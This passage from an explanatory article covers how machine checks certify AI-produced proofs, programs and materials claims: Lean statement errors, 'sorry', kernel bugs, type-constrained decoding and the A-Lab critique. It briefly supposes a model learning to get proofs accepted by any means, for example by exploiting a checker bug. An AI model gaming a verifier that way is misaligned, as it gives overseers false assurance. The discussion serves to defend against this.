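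A rejection is much less informative than an acceptance, because it means only that this particular proof doesn't work, as with `rfl` above. Even a million failures don't show that a statement is false. A valid proof can also be too large for the available computer to check. Anthropic used one of its models to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which Xena's *FLT* (2026) describes as the last of a well-known list of 100 challenges. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard tried to compile the 13 million lines of code and ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he saw it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

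### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks a proof against the formal statement, which may differ from what its author meant. Buzzard's Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a faulty attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The attempted statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when all four letters stand for natural numbers and n is at least 3. It compiles and looks right, but its author forgot to require positive numbers. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and setting a, b and c to 0 and n to 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the statement is false.

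A mistake that leaves a statement with no valid proof does little harm. A system could sample forever and return nothing, which might eventually make somebody reread the statement. Mistakes that make a statement too easy are worse, because the system is more likely to find a proof. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Someone who translates a problem about differences without noticing this may get a trivially true theorem that has little to do with the problem.

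The error can also be in a definition far from the theorem. González (2025), in *MENTA v6*, announced a Lean proof that a certain condition is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function. A reader replied by quoting a comment in the code that called the definition of zeta a stub, or placeholder. If the definition is a placeholder, the theorem is not about zeta, even if its proof is valid.

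Experts can usually spot a wrong statement if it is short and uses familiar definitions, but other statements take much more reading. Buzzard describes a proposed formal version of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions Mathlib doesn't have yet.

Buzzard gives a second example, in which the proof itself is evidence for the statement. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of a large family of algebraic structures. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal statement means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest ones. He considers the existence of a proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right, probably because a wrong definition would leave a genuine group off the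 list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. This reasoning works for a theorem that claims to give a complete list, but not for a statement that may be too weak.

A reader who hasn't checked the formal statement can't assume that a paper's Lean code proves its main theorem. Buzzard looked at the large collection of mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 (13%) had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. These are not translation errors, because OpenAI had never claimed that the code in these cases stated the main theorem. For many of the other papers, nobody had yet done all the checks that Buzzard recommends, though he had no reason to expect failures.

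These mismatches matter more when a model writes both the statement and the proof. If the model translates a problem many times and the system keeps whichever translation it can prove, the selection favours statements that are too easy. Extra attempts are safe only if someone has chosen the correct statement beforehand.

### Hidden assumptions

Lean's `#print axioms` command lists the axioms, or starting assumptions, that a theorem depends on. Most of Mathlib uses three standard axioms that mathematicians generally accept, so a longer list is a reason to look more closely.

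The simplest way to cheat in Lean is to write `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) uses it to prove that 2 = 2 and explains that it would close any other goal, true or false. Lean only gives a warning, so a system that samples until the code compiles, and ignores warnings, could return a "proof" of anything. The `#print axioms` command reveals the use of `sorry` by listing an extra axiom called `sorryAx`.

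People also use such gaps openly, to postpone part of a long project. In *Formalization of quantum field theory*, Douglas (2026) announced a Lean construction of a simple quantum field that was complete except for three assumed theorems. These may well be correct, but the kernel hasn't verified them.

An assumption can also be part of the theorem. The kernel may have checked a proof of "if A is true, then B is true", and since A is in the statement, `#print axioms` does not list it, so a reader who checks only the axioms would miss it. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports that a model settled nine open conjectures, each with a Lean certificate that uses only the three standard axioms. Four of these certificates are for counterexamples, where the code defines an explicit object and proves everything about it. Some of the other problems involve areas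 of geometry that Mathlib doesn't cover yet, so the files separate what they prove outright from what they prove from hypotheses.

### Bugs in the kernel

A kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. The worst kind is a soundness bug, which lets a wrong proof pass. Lean had one, and Buzzard's Xena post links to an account of it from August 2026.

A rare bug in the proof checker matters little when people write the proofs, because they are unlikely to trigger it by accident. Repeated sampling makes triggering it much more likely. Suppose that a statement is false and that one attempt in a million happens to exploit a bug. In a million independent attempts, there is a 63% chance that the checker accepts at least one false proof. The system will then return a false proof, because there is no valid one to return instead. A model that has learned to get proofs accepted by any available means might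 find the bug much sooner.

The usual remedy is to check the proof with other kernels, preferably written by different people in different programming languages, so that a wrong proof would have to exploit a bug in each of them. Extra judges add little when they share many of their mistakes, and kernels could in principle have the same problem, for instance if Lean's logic were flawed and every kernel reproduced the flaw. But a kernel is small enough for someone to write a formal proof about it.

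### The Yang–Mills proof

In October 2026, OpenAI presented a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use this theory to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei, but nobody had previously shown that it makes mathematical sense in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). Existence is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The proof doesn't settle the other half, which concerns the "mass gap", a minimum mass for the theory's particles.

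OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five outside experts led by the physicist David Gross. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, had written an introduction to the prize problem with Witten years before, *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*. The ordinary written version of the proof ran to 1,147 pages. Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the committee planned to release the Lean version first and the written version later.

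In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), committee members Douglas, Gross and colleagues explain that a computer settles whether the Lean proof is valid. The committee therefore didn't need to look for gaps in the proof's logic. The hard question, they write, is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". In early November, they were comparing the definitions and the formal statement with standard physics and mathematics, and checking that the Lean version matched the written one.

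The formal theorem that OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee therefore wrote stronger tests, which the construction passed.

The simple quantum field that Douglas had formalised earlier in the year shows how a theorem can be too weak in this way. It satisfies the Osterwalder–Schrader axioms, a standard list of conditions for a quantum field theory, but its particles never interact. If a theorem stated only that some theory in four dimensions satisfies those axioms, this field would be enough to prove it. The kernel would rightly accept the proof, but nobody would learn anything about nuclear forces from it. The committee has not said whether OpenAI's statement was weak in this way.

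The kernel also doesn't check whether a proof credits earlier work. Douglas and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on. A formal proof has to include or import every fact it uses, but it doesn't have to include the names of the people who discovered those facts.

Even if a statement is correct, the mathematics may not describe nature. *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (2026), a physics paper with its own Lean proofs, warns that much besides the logic can go wrong in physics. It adds a similar construction in two dimensions to build confidence in the physical results.

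### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The function's zeros are closely connected to the distribution of the prime numbers.

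The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) reports that Alpöge did not publish a written version because it would have had more than 250,000 pages. A referee reading 100 pages a day would have needed almost seven years. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared the next day and certified the proof as correct.

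That was possible because people had already done the slow work on the formal statement. It was in Mathlib long before the proof, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how it was added. The same project proved known facts about the formal zeta function, such as that its value at 2 is π²/6. Such facts are a good safeguard against a wrong definition, because a placeholder like González's would be unlikely to satisfy them all.

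Computers could do most of what remained:

- Compiling. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
- Comparing statements. Volunteers wrote a file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly this statement.
- Checking the proof. Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several independent checkers. These ran on an exported file that contained only the proof, so malicious code hidden in the source could not have interfered.

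Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. This guards against a flaw in Lean's logic that every kernel might share. Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026) notes that Claude helped find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and also wrote con-leche. This is less of a concern than it would be if con-leche were a judge giving an opinion, because kernels written by other people also accepted the proof.

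Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks on university computers. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems used only the three standard axioms, and a second kernel found no errors in the roughly 1.5 million declarations the theorems depend on.

Alpöge's code proves five theorems, one about zeta and four about a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. The word "generalized" in that title could be misread, because mathematicians sometimes also use "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for larger families, which these theorems do not cover. The name of a result can suggest more than its formal statement says, and only a person who reads the statement will notice.

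Checking the proof took a day, but understanding it will take much longer. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, over 200 times shorter than the original, and six kernels accepted it. Rubinstein also used several AI models to draft an explanation for human readers. The 265-page draft reduces the argument to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. The Lean proof covers the missing parts, so nobody doubts the theorem because of them, but a mathematician can't yet follow the whole argument on paper. According to Huxiu, the million-dollar prize also requires formal publication, at least two years of public scrutiny and general acceptance.

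Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis appeared online on the day of Alpöge's announcement. It was an ordinary written draft without Lean code. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. Even if they had found none, the draft would still have needed expert readers, because failing to find an error in 940 pages is fairly weak evidence that there isn't one.

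### Proofs that programs are correct

The same method works for computer programs. A specification states what a program must do, and a proof shows that the program meets it on every permitted input. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* (Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues) argues that benchmarks for coding models should require such proofs.

Part of their argument is a simple calculation. Suppose that a program fails on a share ε of inputs, and that k tests use inputs drawn at random. It passes all of them with probability

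$$(1-\varepsilon)^k.$$

A program that fails on one input in 10,000 will pass 1,000 random tests about 90% of the time. Well-chosen tests do better, but whoever writes them has to think of the right cases. For nearly a decade, a search function in the Java programming language contained an error that appeared only with very long lists. The function added two positions in the list to find the midpoint, and the sum could exceed the largest number that fit in the space available.

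Tests also can't show that a program always finishes, since one that is still running might stop a minute later or never. No method can decide for every program whether it finishes, but a proof can show that a particular one does. The proof only needs to identify a quantity that shrinks at every step and can't shrink forever, like the number k in the proof that 0 + n = n.

Amrollahi and colleagues measured how often models could supply these proofs on two collections of small programming tasks in Lean, Verina (189 tasks) and VeriBench (153). Each task asks for one function, specified by a precondition, which describes the permitted inputs, and a postcondition, which describes the right output. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, the precondition might be that the list isn't empty. The postcondition could be that the output is in the list and that nothing in the list is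 larger.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 each wrote one program per task, which went through these stages:

1. Lean tries to compile the program. If it fails, the model gets up to three more tries.
2. Lean runs the tests that come with the task. A program that fails one goes no further.
3. The model tries to prove that its program meets the specification. It has up to 50 attempts, and after each failure it sees Lean's error message.
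4. If all of these fail, the model gets up to 50 attempts to prove the opposite, by finding a permitted input for which the output is wrong.

Unlike in basic repeated sampling, the error messages let each attempt build on the one before. The attempts are therefore not independent, so the simple formula for coverage doesn't apply. The kernel's guarantee still holds, because it depends only on the final proof.

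| Result | Verina, Opus 4.6 | Verina, GPT-5.1 | VeriBench, Opus 4.6 | VeriBench, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not compile | 37 | 45 | 32 | 57 |
| Failed a test | 10 | 8 | 61 | 52 |
| Passed the tests, proved correct | 29 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Passed the tests, proved wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed the tests, no proof either way | 113 | 101 | 59 | 43 |

On Verina, Opus 4.6 wrote 142 programs that passed the tests and proved 29 of them (20%) correct. On VeriBench, it proved one program out of 60 correct. Requiring a proof would have meant discarding most of the programs that passed, many of which were probably correct.

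The experiment found no errors that the tests had missed, so the last row is not a count of such errors. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the programs may have been correct, or that the model may have failed to find the inputs that break them. They think the first is more plausible because the tasks are simple. The table therefore shows how rarely these models could produce a certificate within the budget, and isn't evidence that the tests on these two benchmarks are poor.

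Each reply was also limited to just 4,096 tokens, and each Lean run to two minutes. Newer models have produced formal proofs with millions of lines, so they would probably do much better on functions this small.

As evidence that tests miss real errors, Amrollahi and colleagues took six faults from SWE-bench, a collection of software issues. Developers had accidentally accepted these faults into real projects and later repaired them. The researchers wrote a specification in Lean for each piece of code. In all six cases, the specification distinguished the faulty code from the repaired version, while the project's own tests could not. But they chose the cases and wrote the specifications after the developers had found the faults. Someone writing the specifications beforehand might have overlooked the same cases as the people who wrote the tests.

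### When the specification is wrong

The main objection to requiring proofs is that specifications are hard to write and can be wrong. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and its proof is easy. If a system samples programs until one has a valid proof, it may well return the empty-list program before any real sorting program, because real sorting programs are much harder to prove correct. The specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

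A specification may also describe a simpler machine than the one that runs the program. Amrollahi and colleagues list the Java error among those that a specification would catch, but that depends on how the specification represents numbers. Lean's natural numbers have no upper limit, so a proof that uses them would not reveal the error in adding two large positions. To catch it, the specification's author has to remember to use numbers of limited size, as the computer does.

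Sorting has a definition that everyone accepts, but it is much less clear what specification to write for "the error message should be helpful", or for a change that affects dozens of files in a large project. Amrollahi and colleagues call the use of proofs for such software an open question, because the existing Lean benchmarks consist mostly of small functions with prewritten specifications.

The CLEVER benchmark also tests whether a model can write the specification. The model's version must be equivalent to a reference version, which rules out the empty-list trick, but this check works only for tasks where a person has already written a good reference.

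A proof covers inputs that nobody thought to test, but a few tests can still help because they may show that the specification allows wrong output. The program that always returns an empty list has a valid proof, yet it fails a test that asks it to sort 3, 1, 2.

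## Type checking and the checking of unfinished work

Proving that a program meets its full specification takes a lot of work, but many programmers rely every day on a guarantee that takes much less, which they get from a type checker. The checker examines a program without running it and works out the type of each part, which is the kind of value it will produce, such as a number, a piece of text or a list. If the types don't fit together, for instance because the program would multiply a number by a name, the checker rejects the program. With some extra work, a type checker can also check a program while a model is still writing it.

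### What a type checker certifies

Milner (1978), in *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming*, proved that a well-typed program cannot "go wrong", by which he meant misuse a value, for example by adding a number to a truth value or calling a number as if it were a function. He also proved that his checking algorithm accepts only well-typed programs, so it is a sound checker for this kind of error. The algorithm was already part of the programming language ML, and Milner reports that in nearly two years of use it had caught a significant proportion of programming errors.

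The algorithm isn't complete, because it also rejects some programs that would run without trouble. Milner's example is a function that applies a given operation to two values. Someone might want to use it to reverse a list of numbers and a list of words. Reversing works on both, but Milner's rules require the two values to have the same type, so the checker rejects the program.

Modern textbooks divide the guarantee into two parts, an approach that goes back to Wright and Felleisen (1994), in *A Syntactic Approach to Type Soundness*. The textbook chapter *Type Safety* states them for a small language of numbers and text:

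- Preservation: when a well-typed expression takes a step of calculation, the result has the same type.
- Progress: a well-typed expression is either a finished value or can take another step.

For example, (1 + 2) + 4 has the type "number". One step turns it into 3 + 4, which is still a number, and another turns it into 7, a finished value. The expression 3 + "cat" is stuck because it is not a finished value and no rule applies to it. Preservation and progress together imply that a well-typed program never gets stuck. Software Foundations' *Properties of STLC* gives computer-checkable proofs of both properties for another small language.

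Even some obvious errors fall outside this guarantee. Dividing 3 by 0 is well typed, since both are numbers. *Type Safety* describes two remedies. The type checker could require evidence that the divisor isn't zero, but it would then reject too many harmless programs. Most languages instead check the divisor when the program runs and report an error if it is zero.

A program can also run without any error and give the wrong answer. This function in TypeScript, a widely used language for websites, should return the larger of two numbers:

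```
function larger(a: number, b: number): number {
  return a < b ? a : b;
}
```

The middle line means "if a is less than b, return a, otherwise return b", so the function returns the smaller number. The type checker accepts the function because it takes two numbers and returns a number, so the checker would also accept one that takes two numbers and always returns 7.

Type checking is therefore a weak way to select programs. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, had several older models write TypeScript solutions to the HumanEval tasks. Of the programs by Qwen-2.5-32B, 98.1% compiled, meaning they passed the syntax and type checks, and 82.3% passed the tests. So 17.7% were wrong, and about 89% of those wrong programs (15.8% of the total) still compiled. For the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, the figure was 87%. The official tests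 in the benchmark audits described earlier let through only about a quarter of the wrong programs.

### More precise types

A more precise type rules out more wrong programs. Milner's system could already express that a function takes a list of items of any type and returns a list of the same type. If the function cannot inspect or create items, it can only rearrange, repeat or drop the ones it receives.

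Some languages, including Lean, go further with dependent types, which can refer to particular values. A type can then describe how the result must relate to the inputs. For a function that should return the larger of two natural numbers a and b, possible types include:

| Required result | Wrong functions that still pass |
|---|---|
| A number | Return the smaller one, return a + b, always return 7 |
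| A number c with a ≤ c and b ≤ c | Return a + b |
| A number c with a ≤ c and b ≤ c, and either c = a or c = b | None |

The last type is a complete specification. To satisfy it, the function must return the number and a proof that it meets the conditions, and the type checker checks the proof. Lean treats every theorem as a type and every proof as a program of that type, so the kernel that checks its proofs is a type checker. Types can therefore provide anything from an easy check that most wrong programs pass to a full proof of correctness. A more precise type generally requires more work from whoever writes the program.

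### Rejecting a program before it is finished

An ordinary compiler is of little use on half a program, because nearly every unfinished program contains an error, such as a bracket that nobody has closed yet. The useful question is whether some continuation would make the program well typed. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, built a checker that answers this question for a large part of TypeScript, and used it as follows:

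1. The software draws the model's next token as usual.
2. The checker determines whether the program so far, plus this token, can still become a well-typed program.
3. If it can, the software adds the token. Otherwise it sets the token's probability to zero and draws again.
4. The model may stop only when the program is complete and well typed.

One of their examples is a function that should decide whether a piece of text represents a whole number. The model has written this much:

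```
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The built-in function `parseInt` requires text as its first input, but `num` is a number. The checker treats five possible continuations as follows:

| Continuation | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `;` | Reject | The bracket is still open |
| `ber` | Reject | The program has not defined anything called `number` |
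| `()` | Reject | `num` is not a function |
| `, 10)` | Reject | The first input would be a number |
| `.toString()` | Accept | This turns the number into text |

A syntax check alone would catch only the first mistake. CodeLlama 34B, a model from 2023, generated the fourth continuation when it ran without the type checker, and the resulting program didn't compile. With the checker, it generated the fifth.

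To accept `.toString()`, the checker has to establish that a number can be converted to text. It searches through types, starting from "number" and following each available operation to the type of its result. Numbers have a `toString` operation that returns text, the type that `parseInt` needs. Some operations lead to ever more complicated types, and the search skips the most complicated ones so that it ends. The checker may therefore reject a beginning that has a well-typed continuation, but it never accepts one that has none.

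Mündler and colleagues generated four programs for each of 159 HumanEval tasks, 636 per model. The table gives the results for three of the six models:

| Model | Did not compile, without the checker | With it | Correct, without the checker | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 103 | 44 | 29.1% | 30.2% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 86 | 28 | 41.0% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17 | 2 | 79.6% | 81.8% |

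Across all six models, type checking reduced the number of programs that didn't compile by 75%, while a perfect syntax check would have reduced it by only 9%. Correctness improved much less. With Gemma 2 2B, 59 more programs compiled but only about seven more were correct, whereas with Qwen2.5 32B, 15 more compiled and about 14 more were correct. The difference is probably because a stronger model's type errors are more often slips in an otherwise correct program.

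Some programs still failed to compile because the model never finished them. After the checker blocked its most likely token, the model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the time or length limit. The method also took 39% longer on a typical HumanEval program.

### When the checker blocks correct code

Mündler and colleagues used the checker only when a first attempt without it had failed to compile, because the checker did not cover all of TypeScript. A program that doesn't compile can't be correct, so the second attempt could not make the result worse.

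When Biagiola and colleagues applied the same checker to every program from the start, with the same six models, correctness fell. For Qwen-2.5-32B on HumanEval, it dropped from 82.3% to 72.3%, and the share of programs that compiled fell from 98.1% to 90.9%, partly because some programs reached the limits. Programs written without the checker were more often correct in all but two comparisons, where the difference was not statistically significant.

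In one task, a model was about to call a function named `isPalindrome` before defining it. TypeScript allows this, but the checker doesn't support it. The model had already written `is` when the checker blocked the rest of the name, so the model continued with `isNaN`, an existing function that tests whether something is not a number. The finished program was incorrect, although it was well typed. The checker would also have rejected 982 (23%) of the 4,231 programs that Gemma-2-2B wrote without it and that compiled.

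An incomplete checker does more harm with unfinished programs than with finished ones. If it wrongly rejects a finished program, the system draws another, but after a wrongly rejected token the model has to continue from a beginning it would not normally have written, and may never recover.

Training can help a model adapt to the checker. Biagiola and colleagues rewarded Qwen-2.5-32B for programs that the checker accepted, which raised its correctness with the checker from 72.3% to 77.6%. The retrained model still did better without the checker, at 82.0%.

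Biagiola and colleagues also tested a complete checker, meaning one that never blocks a valid file, on TOML, a simple format for settings files. It checked only syntax. The share of Gemma-2-2B's files that exactly matched the reference rose from 31.3% to 48.1%. Qwen-2.5-32B gained one percentage point, and a newer model with 80 billion parameters gained nothing because it hardly ever made syntax errors. They then changed a single rule, forbidding the optional space before an equals sign. The newest model's score fell from 62.5% to 1.9%, mostly because it ran out of time. It could still express everything under the new rule, but it strongly tended to write that space.

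Even a sound and complete early check changes which programs a model produces, an effect that *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) calls distortion. Suppose that 90% of a model's programs start with line A and 10% with line B, and that only 1% of those starting with A are well typed, while all of those starting with B are. If a system samples finished programs and keeps the well-typed ones, 92% of the programs it keeps will start with B. With an early check, 90% will start with A, because the check allows any line that can still lead to a well-typed program. After A, the checker forces the model into continuations it would have chosen only 1% of the time. *Learning to Guarantee Type Correctness in Code Generation through Type-Guided Program Synthesis* (2025) makes the related criticism that blocking tokens doesn't teach the model anything about types.

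Later work aims to make early checks more complete or easier to build. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) describes a syntax checker with a formal proof that, under stated assumptions, it allows exactly the tokens that can still lead to a valid text. *Generative Compilation* (2026) describes a method for Rust, a language with strict typing rules, that does not require a new checker. The method fills the gaps in an unfinished program with placeholders so that the ordinary Rust compiler can check it and report errors while the model is still writing.

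*AGDecode* (2026) points out that checks on meaning generally take much more time than checks on syntax. *ChopChop* (2025) lets users supply their own rules about what a program must do, and reduces each rule to the question of whether any possible completion is a valid program. For some rules, answering that question is as hard as solving the whole problem.

### A finished answer that is easy to check

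Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove this with Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit combines inputs, each 0 or 1, into a single output using the operations AND, OR and NOT. The task is to choose inputs that make the output 1. Checking a finished answer is easy, because a computer only has to work through the operations once.

Now suppose that a system sets the inputs one at a time, and a critic judges each step. A step is good if the remaining inputs can still be set so that the output is 1. Sunkaraneni and colleagues take any circuit ψ with inputs u and build a larger one with an extra input x₀:

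$$C(x_0,u)=x_0\lor\psi(u),$$

where ∨ means OR. The critic has to judge the step x₀ = 0:

1. Before this step, a solution certainly exists, because x₀ = 1 makes the output 1 whatever the other inputs are.
2. After the step, the output of C is the same as the output of ψ.
3. The step is therefore good if some choice of u makes ψ output 1, and bad if none does.

Here are two small choices for ψ, each with two inputs:

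| u₁ | u₂ | First ψ: (u₁ OR u₂) AND NOT u₁ | Second ψ: (u₁ OR u₂) AND NOT u₁ AND NOT u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the first ψ, setting x₀ to 0 is a good step, because u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 1 complete the solution. With the second, the same step can't lead to a solution. To tell these cases apart, the critic must check whether the column for ψ contains a 1. That takes at most four rows here, but the table for a circuit with 100 inputs has about 10^30 rows, and a computer checking a billion rows a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

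Some methods are better than checking every row, but nobody knows one that is fast for all circuits. Deciding whether a circuit can output 1 is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Judging the step x₀ = 0 is exactly as hard, even though the circuit C is trivial to solve by setting x₀ to 1.

Even an unreliable critic would be too powerful. Suppose a fast critic never rejects a good step and rejects every bad one with probability at least 1%. Running it 110 times on the step x₀ = 0 would produce at least one rejection about two thirds of the time if ψ can never output 1, and no rejections if it can. More repetitions would make the answer almost certain. The argument works for any rejection rate that shrinks no faster than one over a fixed power of the problem's size. Such a critic would therefore place coNP inside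 RP and give a fast randomised method for every problem in NP, which most researchers believe is impossible, though nobody has proved it.

This conclusion requires the critic to be uniform, meaning that a single procedure handles every circuit and every step. For any particular circuit, a perfect critic of the step x₀ = 0 trivially exists, because either always accepting or always rejecting is correct, but using that critic requires knowing which.

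The result is also about the worst case, so it doesn't prevent useful early checks for many practical problems. Mündler and colleagues' type checker works because a well-typed program is easy to finish, using 0 for any missing number and an empty string for any missing text. But unfinished programs are hardest to check with the types that certify the most about a finished program. If a dependent type states a full specification, finishing the program can require proving a difficult theorem, and no procedure can decide for every statement whether it has a proof.

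### What it costs to check only at the end

A final check lets a system choose among finished answers, while a check on each step also guides the search, because the system can replace a bad step before building on it. The advantage of checking each step grows quickly with the length of the solution.

Suppose that a solution takes 50 steps, each step is good with probability 0.9, and a single bad step spoils the result. A complete attempt succeeds with probability

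$$0.9^{50}\approx 0.0052,$$

or about once in 194 attempts. With only a final check, the system generates about 9,700 steps on average before it succeeds. With a perfect check on each step, it redraws only the bad steps. Each good step takes 1/0.9 draws on average, so the whole solution takes about 56.

| Steps in the solution | Attempts needed, final check only | Steps generated, final check only | Steps generated, each step checked |
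|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 29 | 11 |
| 50 | 194 | 9,700 | 56 |
| 100 | 37,600 | 3.8 million | 111 |
| 200 | 1.4 billion | 280 billion | 222 |

Checking each step keeps the work proportional to the answer's length, whereas the number of attempts grows exponentially with length when there is only a final check.

The check on each step doesn't have to be perfect if there is also a sound final check. Suppose that it accepts every good step but catches only some of the bad ones. For the solution with 50 steps:

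| Bad steps caught | Complete attempts that are correct | Attempts needed | Steps generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 194 | 9,700 |
| Half | 6.7% | 15 | 790 |
| 90% | 58% | 1.7 | 95 |
| All | 100% | 1 | 56 |

Catching just half of the bad steps reduces the work by a factor of about 12. Early type checking can help this way even though most wrong programs are well typed, as long as it doesn't block correct code and a stronger check, such as a set of tests, is run on the finished program.

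Without a final check, errors in judging individual steps accumulate. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that if each step has at most an ε chance of being bad, the chance of failure over L steps is at most L × ε, even if later steps depend on earlier ones. To guarantee a 95% success rate over 50 steps, ε can be no more than 0.1%. Their experiments mostly tested choosing among finished answers, so they provide little evidence of how often real critics of intermediate steps are that reliable.

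## New materials and hypotheses: when the only test is an experiment

A computer can test thousands of programs in an hour. Computers can also propose millions of new materials, but a chemist usually has to try to make a material to find out whether it can exist. In Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab*, the Berkeley materials scientist Gerbrand Ceder says that a lucky chemist succeeds in two weeks, while an unlucky one may have nothing after six months.

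### Millions of predicted crystals

In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced results from GNoME, an AI system that predicts new crystals. In *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, Merchant and Cubuk (2023) reported 2.2 million predicted crystals, including 380,000 stable ones that might be useful in future technologies.

A material is "stable", in the technical sense used here, if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into other materials. Stability is a useful guide to whether anyone can make a material, but it doesn't settle the question. Diamond isn't stable in this sense, because carbon has a slightly lower energy as graphite, yet diamonds exist. A compound may also be stable even though every practical recipe for it produces something else.

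According to the summary site LabIndex, experiments have confirmed 736 of GNoME's structures, or about 0.2% of the stable ones. We can't tell from this how many of the other 99.8% are right, because hardly anyone has tried to make them, the 736 are not a random sample, and the figure leaves out failed attempts.

### A laboratory run by robots

On the same day, a team from Berkeley and Google DeepMind described the A-Lab, a laboratory in which robots make and examine powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71%.

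The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated materials, and the team cross-checked them against Google DeepMind's calculations. The A-Lab was therefore not a direct test of GNoME's list. For each target, it worked as follows:

1. A model trained on published recipes suggests up to five sets of ingredients, based on similar known materials. Another model suggests a temperature.
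2. Robots weigh and mix the ingredients, heat them in a furnace and grind the result into a fine powder.
3. A machine measures how the powder scatters X-rays, and software estimates which materials it contains.
4. If the target makes up more than half of the powder, the attempt is a success. Otherwise, another program uses the results to propose new recipes, until one works or none are left.

The X-ray measurement works because the atoms in a crystal form regular layers. X-rays bounce off these layers strongly at certain angles, which depend on the distances between the layers. Chemists use the resulting pattern of peaks to identify the crystal. But two different crystals can have almost the same pattern, and the pattern of a mixture contains the peaks of everything in it.

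The A-Lab had no measured patterns for its targets, so its software simulated them from the predicted structures. For each target, the team trained a neural network on simulated patterns of the target and of known materials with the same elements. To identify what a powder contained, the software combined the votes of 100 versions of the network, each with random parts removed. A second program then used Rietveld refinement, which adjusts details of the proposed crystals, such as the distances between atoms, until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible.

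### Why other chemists disagreed

Soon after publication, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, pointed out what he called "very serious problems" with the analysis, Chemistry World reported. He then reviewed the work in full with Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others. Their review, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concludes that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials.

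They examined 43 products, the original 41 and two more that the A-Lab's team had made by treating failed samples by hand. The A-Lab had classed 36 of these as full successes, and Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four problems with 35 of the 36:

- For 18, the calculated pattern matched the measured one very poorly, often missing strong peaks.
- For 24, the data did not show that the product was the predicted crystal and not a known "disordered" version of it.
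- For 8, the structure that the A-Lab's team fitted to the data was not the one originally predicted.
- Three were compounds that other chemists had already reported.

Disorder was the most common problem. Two metals in a crystal can alternate regularly, like the black and white squares of a chessboard, or be scattered at random over the same positions. Most of the A-Lab's targets were regular versions of materials that chemists already knew in random form. To show that a product was new, the team therefore had to show that its atoms were arranged regularly.

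Regular arrangements often produce extra peaks or change the height of existing ones. Leeman and colleagues looked for these signs in the A-Lab's published patterns:

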